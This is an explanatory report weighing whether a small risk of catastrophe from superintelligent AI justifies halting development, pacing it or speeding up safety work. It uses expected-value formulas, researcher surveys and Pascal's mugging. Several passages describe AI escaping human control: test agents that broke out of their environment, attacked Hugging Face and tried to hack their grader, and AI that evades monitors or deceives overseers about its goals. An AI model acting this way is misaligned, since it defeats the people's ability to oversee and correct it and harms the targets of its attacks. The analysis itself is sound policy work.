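# Does a small risk of catastrophe from superintelligent AI justify halting development, or only faster safety work?

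## The question and the main answers to it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Several companies are trying to build it, and people in the field disagree about how soon they could succeed. In a November 2026 post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also warned that humanity might lose control of an AI that improves itself without constraint.

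The catastrophe at issue is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI could also do milder damage, and some people would slow its development for that reason alone. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), for example, supports a slowdown because rogue AI agents might take over large parts of the internet. Societies can recover from that sort of harm but not from extinction, which is why even people who think extinction improbable argue about what to do.

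*The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, argues in four steps that superintelligent AI would endanger humanity. First, AI progress does not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Second, a superintelligence would very likely act in pursuit of goals. Third, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, because developers do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they or its users intend, which is called the alignment problem. Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence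 with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is extinction. Critics can dispute each step. For example, they can object that Go is a poor guide to AI progress elsewhere because most of what people do lacks fixed rules and a clear winner.

The evidence so far is indirect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. He grants that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of present systems, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

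Many people conclude that a catastrophe from superintelligent AI is possible but unlikely. They then have to decide how to respond to a small risk of such a large loss. Some say that development can continue, but that safety measures should advance as fast as the technology. Others reply that even a small chance of an irreversible loss is a reason to stop, or that the chance is not small.

### Five policies

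The phrases "slowing down" and "going ahead", which public debate often sets against each other, cover at least five policies. These policies differ in their effects on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and on safety work, meaning research and engineering that reduce the chance or size of harm from AI. Safety work includes alignment research, testing and security.

Under unrestricted development, companies build more capable AI as fast as they can, with no duties beyond those of any other business. Few people fully defend this position. Donald Trump comes closest among those with power over AI development. In September 2026 he said of the American lead over China, "I want to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins". But Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*, reports that Trump also accepted that the United States could introduce some guardrails.

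A second policy is to keep developing capabilities at full speed and add enough safety work that safety advances at the same rate. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September 2026 he said of safe and fast development, "You can definitely have both at the same time", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026). He compares AI to cars, in which automatic emergency braking improved alongside engines, as The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) recounts. He told an interviewer that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI companies put 80% into capability. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang expects their balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation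 could grow tenfold. He also says that a company that cannot make its product safe should hold it back, and that if laboratories really had no way to contain their experiments, he would shut them down. Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on and so gains from speed, which is a reason to check his claims but not to assume they are false.

Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can catch up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Two days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, likewise said that progress would continue to be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Raj). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days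 after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which it should not use that model to improve later ones. Altman has suggested a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as adding that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

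A pause would stop development for a limited time, but proposals vary widely in length. A 2023 open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months (The Indian Express). In October 2026, a group of academics proposed a pause of about ten years (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants developers to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible". He wants to use the pause to gain time for an agreement with China on a long slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

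A halt stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely, or until the world meets a stated condition, such as proof that developers can align a superintelligence. It does not take existing systems out of use. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The ban she proposes has no end date. People often mix the terms "pause" and "ban" in this way. Senator Bernie Sanders likewise combines the slogan "Pause AI Development NOW" with a call for a ban on superintelligence, in a dispute covered by Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). When Huang tells a company that has lost control to "take a pause", he means that one company should delay one product.

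These differences are easy to overlook, but they matter for the argument. A reason to withhold one unsafe product is not by itself a reason for every company to slow down, and a reason for every company to slow down may fall well short of justifying an indefinite halt.

### The same-pace argument

This report uses "the same-pace position" for the view that a small risk calls for safety work that advances as fast as capabilities, not for a halt. Its supporters seldom write out the full argument, which has the following premises.

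1. There is a small probability, p, that superintelligence causes a catastrophe.
2. The loss would be so large that even this small p justifies substantial effort to prevent it.
3. A halt would forgo large benefits.
4. Safety work can reduce the risk at a lower cost than a halt, and can advance as fast as capabilities.

Therefore effort should go to safety work and not to a halt.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker comes close to this in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He accepts that the danger is real but sees no realistic path by which AI kills everyone within the next three years. He takes most seriously the possibility that an AI evades the other AI systems monitoring it for long enough to do something terrible, for instance with biological weapons. He argues that companies can lower that risk by spending more on monitoring during training and by delaying when a risky situation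 comes up. Both cost money, so careful companies need a lead over the others, and if they stopped on their own, less careful ones would catch up. (Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.) This argument about rivals applies only to a halt by some companies, so rejecting a halt that binds everybody would require the other premises.

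Huang supports the same policy by different reasoning. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS News the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is 0%. That claim leaves open what he thinks about later, more capable systems. But someone who put p at zero for all dates would not need premises 1 and 2, and would want safety work for ordinary reasons, because customers do not buy unreliable products and courts punish companies that sell dangerous ones. People can therefore support the same policy without accepting the same argument. Their reasons also affect how much safety work the policy includes. Market incentives give a company reason to prevent harms that its customers would notice and that it would survive to pay for, which excludes extinction.

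Most supporters consider the benefits in premise 3 very large. Amodei, who rejects both a halt and full speed, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. On the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) goes further. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence, and that a pause would probably break the flow of investment that progress now depends on. If so, a pause could unintentionally become a halt.

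Premise 4 contains two claims, and the argument depends more on the one about speed. Suppose that safety work is cheap and effective today but improves more slowly than capabilities do. Each new generation of AI would then be harder to control with the tools available, and safety work would remove a smaller share of the risk. A supporter of the same-pace position would have to choose between letting the gap widen and slowing capabilities down. Altman in effect chooses to slow down. He says that competitive pressure should not "let capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring", and accepts that development must be slower as a result. "The same pace" can therefore be a forecast that safety work will keep up with development at full speed, or a rule that capabilities may not run ahead of it. Anyone who holds it as a rule and finds the forecast false is then committed to pacing.

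Every premise is disputed. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the claim that p is small, putting the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Sceptics deny that a small p justifies substantial effort, because multiplying a guess by an enormous loss does not make it a basis for policy. Some people think we would lose less from a halt than is supposed, because today's models would remain in use and nobody has come near exhausting what they can do, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*), which counts against the hope that safety work can keep up.

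### When a halt beats safety work

Faster safety work and a halt can be compared by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without further effort to prevent it, and L the loss if it happens. Safety work removes a fraction e_s of the risk and costs C_s. A halt removes a fraction e_h and costs C_h, which includes the benefits people go without during the halt.

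With safety work, the expected loss that remains is p(1 − e_s)L, and adding the cost of the work gives a total of p(1 − e_s)L + C_s. The total for a halt is p(1 − e_h)L + C_h. The better policy is the one with the smaller total, and rearranging the two gives the condition under which a halt wins. A halt beats safety work if and only if

pL(e_h − e_s) > C_h − C_s

On the left is the additional expected loss that a halt prevents. On the right is what it costs over and above safety work.

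This example uses illustrative figures that nobody has measured: a 1% probability of catastrophe (p), safety work that removes half of the risk (e_s = 0.5), and a halt that removes nine-tenths (e_h = 0.9). Safety work lowers the risk to 0.5% and a halt lowers it to 0.1%, a further 0.4 percentage points. The halt is therefore worth having only if its extra cost is below 0.4% of what is at stake (L). If p is 10% and the other figures are unchanged, the limit is 4%.

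Whether 0.4% is a demanding limit depends on what L includes. If L is the value of everything humanity could still achieve, 0.4% of it is immense, and even a very costly halt could stay within the limit. If L covers only the lives of people now living, 0.4% of it is far smaller, and some of those people would die of diseases that a halt left uncured. L and C_h must count the same people's interests, so it would be a mistake to include all future generations in the loss but only present consumers in the cost of the halt.

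A halt can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than safety work. In an example where p is still 1%, safety work costs 0.1% of L and a halt costs 0.6%. The halt prevents an expected loss of 0.9% of L, for a net gain of 0.3%. Safety work prevents an expected loss of 0.5%, for a net gain of 0.4%. Showing only that a halt is better than carrying on unprotected therefore doesn't answer the same-pace position.

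But its supporters cannot rely on a small p either. Suppose one person puts the probability at 1% and thinks safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, while another puts it at 10% and thinks safety work would remove eight-tenths. Both think a halt would remove nine-tenths. The most extra cost they should accept for a halt is 0.8% of L for the first person and 1% for the second. Although their probabilities differ tenfold, they should have nearly the same attitude to a halt. Resolving much of the public disagreement over probabilities could therefore leave the policy question unsettled.

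Much of the disagreement between informed people is about e_s. Amodei says that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. This amounts to saying that e_s can come close to 1. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint seems fair for the opening pages of Amodei's essay, which describe what careful builders would do without showing that it would be enough for a superintelligence. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, so on his view e_s is low at present speeds, however much money goes into safety work.

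The value of e_h is no more certain. A halt that one country observes and another ignores might remove little of the risk, or even add to it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who answered Sanders with the question "Pause to do what?", argues that stopping now could make an AI takeover more likely. If e_h is lower than e_s, the left side of the condition is negative, and a halt that sacrifices more than safety work does cannot be worth choosing at any probability. C_h also grows with each year of forgone benefits. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that had stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, given how attractive the technology is. If she is right, C_h has an upper limit, though it may not if wolajacy is right about investment.

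A halt and safety work can be combined, though the comparison so far treats them as alternatives. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when safety requires it. A society can invest in all three at once, and evaluating risk would show when restraint was necessary. Lifland wants a pause largely because it would give safety research time. Pacing combines more safety work with somewhat slower capabilities progress.

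For someone who already supports safety work, the question is how much a halt would add. In the example, safety work leaves half of a 1% risk. If a halt removed nine-tenths of that remainder, the two together would remove 95% of the original risk, and adding the halt would be worth up to 0.45% of L. This assumes that neither measure affects how well the other works, which is doubtful. A halt might make safety work more effective by giving researchers more time. But it would also deprive them of newer models to study, and Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models available then were weak.

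## How small the probability is, and whether very small ones should count

People who call the risk from superintelligence small can mean very different probabilities. Some mean one in a million or less, a chance most people ignore in daily life. Others mean about 1%. Still others mean 10% or more, which they call small because survival would still be much more likely.

The argument about a halt changes with the size of the probability. The table gives the expected deaths at each probability if extinction would kill eight billion people. The last column is based on the earlier illustrative assumption that safety work removes half of the risk and a halt removes nine-tenths.

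| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Further expected deaths a halt prevents, compared with safety work |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 80 million | 32 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 320 million |

If the probability is one in a million, someone who counts only people now alive should reject a halt that would cause more than about 3,200 deaths, for instance by delaying a new medicine. Supporters of a halt would have to show that it would do very little harm, or count the enormous number of people who might live in the future. At 1%, they can make a serious case without counting future generations, because the threshold rises to 32 million deaths, about half the number worldwide each year. At 10%, calling the risk small is misleading. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat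 a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Supporters of the same-pace position can still defend it at 10%, but they have to argue that safety work removes nearly as much of the risk as a halt, or that a halt does enormous harm.

A probability also means little without a period of time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of catastrophe. A 10% chance within a decade is only about 1% a year if the danger is spread evenly, and somebody could honestly describe it by either number.

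This calculation assumes the danger continues at the same rate. If it comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence, a 1% chance remains 1% however long humanity lives afterwards. Two people who both say "1%" may therefore disagree a great deal about the total danger.

### Current estimates

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published the fourth round of one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The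 median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers gave these answers in December 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. The organisers also suspect that they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey sampled.

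Respondents disagreed widely, which the median does not show. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the mean answer to the same question in the 2023 round was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

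A low response rate is a further worry. A reader commenting on the 2023 results, which AI Impacts posted online, argued that researchers who are not concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey at all. The reader granted that the organisers had tried to guard against this and had found no sign of it at the level of individual questions. But the problem is hard to rule out completely, because there is little evidence of how people who skipped the survey would have answered.

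The choice of respondents can matter even more than the response rate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question, asked of the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The wording and answer format differed slightly, but the main reason for the high mean is probably that people who come to an event about extinction are more worried about it than other people.

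According to Portfolio, AI Impacts asked the researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic. Among respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, while 72% wanted more safety research. More respondents gave a probability of at least 10% than wanted slower development, so some probably hold something like the same-pace position without thinking the risk is tiny.

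Forecasting panels tend to produce lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked this separately for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers and for one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median expert answered as follows.

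| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row is more relevant to superintelligence. Extinction is worse than the outcome in the question, so the experts' probability for extinction should be lower than these figures. But the question leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. According to IDM, the institute's earlier tournament produced an estimate near 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. Kauk notes that experts and superforecasters in that tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten.

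The definition of catastrophe can change the estimates even more. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Both thresholds are far below extinction, so these results are weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

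Individual researchers' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Business Today (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction within the decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists second-hand figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. That list mixes estimates of extinction with estimates of something broader.

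Irving says his figure of about 50% is not precise. He uses it to express that several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. His number does not rest on a long record of similar cases, as a weather forecaster's 50% does. But it is a fair summary of his reasons for urgency, and a reader who thinks those debates have clear answers should move away from 50%.

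### Multiplying the ways to survive

The probability of catastrophe can be estimated in parts instead of guessed as a single number. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us (oversight). On this model, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

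The probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities: that no technical barrier appears, that no ban takes hold given no technical barrier, that alignment fails given both of those failures, and that oversight fails given the other three. If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

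The table gives their main examples. The last column is additional arithmetic that removes the ban from the calculation, for a reason given below.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
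| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Modest disagreements about each step produce huge differences in the result. Cappelen and colleagues compare a strong optimist with a pessimist whose probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high. They mistakenly apply this ratio to the probabilities of survival, which are 99.99% and about 34% and so differ only by a factor of about three.

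They conclude that the probability of destruction is at least about 5%. If you are 80% confident that a technical barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, there is still a 20% chance that it does. To keep the probability of destruction below 5%, you would then need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us. They think that much confidence is hard to defend, given the difficulties facing each way of surviving.

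The argument usefully challenges people who dismiss the risk without saying why humanity would survive. But the 5% figure depends on the judgment that the difficulties are serious, and the multiplication adds no evidence for that judgment. The figure also depends on which ways of surviving are listed. If there were a fifth, with a 50% chance of working when the others had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%. The estimate can just as easily be too low, if it treats related failures as independent. Alignment and oversight, for example, could both fail because an AI is very good at deceiving people about its goals. If oversight always failed when alignment did, the moderate optimist's risk would double to 12.5%.

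Cappelen and colleagues also use a different period and definition from the surveys. They consider a few thousand years, and they include near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not AI merely taking political control. The long period matters because, as they point out, small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. A risk of 0.1% a year, if it continued, would reach about 95% over 3,000 years. Someone could consistently accept their 5% and expect no catastrophe this century.

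Most importantly for a decision about halting, one of their four ways to survive is a halt, so their estimate of the danger is lower if they expect humanity to ban the research. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs the probability of catastrophe without one, which the last column gives. For the cultural plateau fan, excluding a ban raises the risk from about 48% to 68%. In a footnote, they recognise the problem and suggest that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more useful for choosing between strategies.

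The surveys have the same problem, though it is harder to see. A researcher who answers 5% may believe the danger would be 20% if nobody did anything more, but expect governments and companies to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, some forecasters gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. Anyone who treats such an answer as the risk without further effort, and then subtracts the benefits of safety work to compare it with a halt, counts the same safety work twice.

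### Do the numbers measure anything?

Many sceptics think these estimates are worthless. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases of a species building something more intelligent than itself. An engineer can sometimes use well-tested theory to calculate the risk of an event that has never happened, but there is no such theory of superintelligence. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. A good record on questions about elections or next year's technology does not show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk, and nobody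 could build a record on extinction itself.

Agreement on a round number such as 10% adds little evidence that it is right. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written. People read published estimates too, which may partly explain why 10% is a popular answer, and people who have all heard the same figure are not independent sources.

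Other sceptics give reasons to think the risk is low. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that present systems improve particular parts of their own machinery under human direction, which is very different from improving themselves indefinitely without help. He compares this to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but are still far from assembling components that sustain one another. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, major advances in AI that need new ideas will still come from people, and he calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

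The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a self-improving AI will follow automatically once the parts exist, but a weaker reason to be confident that one will not. Researchers can test and change software far faster than they can assemble a cell, and difficulty in one field is only limited evidence of difficulty in another. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AI could threaten humanity without superintelligence, if millions of systems with roughly human abilities controlled large parts of the economy and the military. Klainerman's argument should lower the estimate of someone who expects runaway self-improvement in the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

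The objection that the numbers measure nothing counts equally against high and low estimates, so someone who accepts it cannot then claim that the risk is one in a million. That estimate also requires a lot of confidence. In the survival-story calculation, each of the four ways to survive would need about a 97% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument concludes that a risk is extremely small, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the risk it calculates. Suppose an argument concludes that AI is perfectly safe, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then at least one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than one in a million.

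We therefore cannot determine from the estimates whether the probability is 2% or 20%. But they show that many people who know the field well consider the risk far from negligible, which makes it hard to justify confidence in a figure as low as one in a million. A government has to choose a policy even if it never states a probability. If it allows development to continue because the danger is speculative, it is assuming that the danger is low enough to accept.

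### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that people should not act on very small probabilities, even if the estimates are meaningful. On this view, the argument for preventing extinction is like a confidence trick.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the trick in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a name he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger raises the reward, claiming magical powers that let him grant an immense number of extra days of happy life. If Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion, and the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than a wallet. Whatever probability Pascal chooses, the mugger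 can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Somebody who always maximises expected value, and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, therefore has to hand over the wallet.

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, they can end up poor and close to death by taking a series of bets that they will almost certainly lose. Choosing the threshold is difficult. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 because that was about the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next day, and such a man does not worry about it. Monton's threshold is far lower, on the order of one in a quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, people would treat a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as zero, but under Monton's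 they would give it full weight.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe can be divided into many specific possibilities, such as a catastrophe on a particular day by a particular method, each of which could fall below the threshold. Someone who ignored each of them separately would ignore the whole 1%. Similarly, if a million people each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, together they ignore a roughly 63% chance that at least one of them will cause one.

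Some philosophers think the mugging is strange but does not refute the reasoning behind it. Fanaticism, in their sense, is the view that for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above zero, there is some finite outcome so good that having that probability of it is better than the guarantee. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In his main example, a donor can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a minuscule chance of making an astronomical number of blissful lives possible. Wilkinson accepts that preferring the research seems absurd, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems.

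Wilkinson's central argument starts from a trade that seems reasonable: accepting a very slightly lower probability of success in return for a vastly better prize. If this trade is always an improvement, one can start with a certain prize and repeat the trade until the probability is minuscule and the prize enormous. If each prospect is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, known as fanaticism, one must hold that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighs any improvement in the prize, or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step. Wilkinson adds that some rules for avoiding fanaticism make a choice today depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. This happens if extra value counts for less when the universe already contains more of it.

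Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turn this into a general result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years for another small reduction in probability, and keeps making such offers. Each trade looks attractive. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10 to the power of 50,000 years with less than one chance in 10 to the power of 21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die at once.

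Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for judging such prospects has at least one of three unwelcome results. A reckless rule requires making the whole series of trades. A timid rule requires, at some point, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining rules give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Critics who object that expected value leads to absurd conclusions in extreme cases therefore also have to say which absurd conclusion they accept instead.

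Recklessness does not automatically favour a halt. Anyone who thinks a minuscule chance of losing an astronomically valuable future can justify stopping must also accept that a minuscule chance of superintelligence being the only way to reach such a future can justify going ahead. They might then have to compare two wild guesses, each of which outweighs every ordinary consideration.

### Does the comparison fit AI?

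The Pascal's mugging objection mostly does not apply to AI risk, because the number of people now alive is fixed, whereas the mugger can always promise more to make up for doubts. At a one-in-a-million probability, the death of all eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. Governments in rich countries often spend millions of dollars to prevent one expected death (a later section explains how they set the amount). By that standard, removing this risk would be worth tens of billions of dollars, even without counting future generations. Aviation regulators act on even smaller chances. Because there are so many flight hours, they require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

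An expected 8,000 deaths would not necessarily justify a halt. A worldwide stop could easily cost more than tens of billions of dollars, and could delay treatments that would save more than 8,000 people. So if safety work is reasonably effective, the same-pace position is probably right for someone who puts the risk at one in a million and counts only present people. That person can support safety work without falling for Pascal's mugging, and can take extinction seriously while opposing a halt.

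The estimates people give are much higher. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, but even a 0.01% risk would mean 800,000 expected deaths. A 1% risk is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely buy insurance against less likely events. The dispute over fanaticism gives no reason to ignore a risk that large.

The objection has more force against two other arguments. In one, a supporter of a halt concedes that the risk is one in a million, or one in a billion, but replies that trillions of future lives are at stake. This argument does depend on multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one. Whether to accept its conclusion depends partly on which of Beckstead and Thomas's unwelcome results seems least bad.

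The other concerns what one person can achieve. The risk could be 10% while the chance that a particular donation or protest prevents the catastrophe is one in a billion. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that chance is still worth eight expected lives, which compares well with most charities if the donation is modest. But an estimate of one in a billion is hard to trust, and the same action could plausibly do a similar amount of harm. A treaty among the major AI powers, however, could change a large part of the risk, so its supporters do not need to appeal to tiny probabilities.

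## What a given risk justifies when the benefits are counted

Someone who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether to build superintelligence at all and how much to spend on making it safe. If the benefits are large, a 1% risk, for example, may be worth taking, and reducing it may also be worth a great deal of money.

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of superintelligence justify. Their results range from accepting a 97% risk of extinction to giving up superintelligence because of a small risk. Most of the difference comes from what they count as a benefit and whose benefits they count.

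### A threshold for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an illness that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because forgoing superintelligence would not keep people safe the way refusing to play does.

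Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Let m0 be a person's annual chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 that chance after a successful launch. If the annual chance of dying stays constant, the average remaining life in years is 1 divided by that chance, so a 1-in-40 chance gives 40 years. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

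Without superintelligence, a person can expect a remaining life worth q0/m0. With it, the person gets q1/m1, but only with probability 1 − x. Launching is therefore better for people now alive if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

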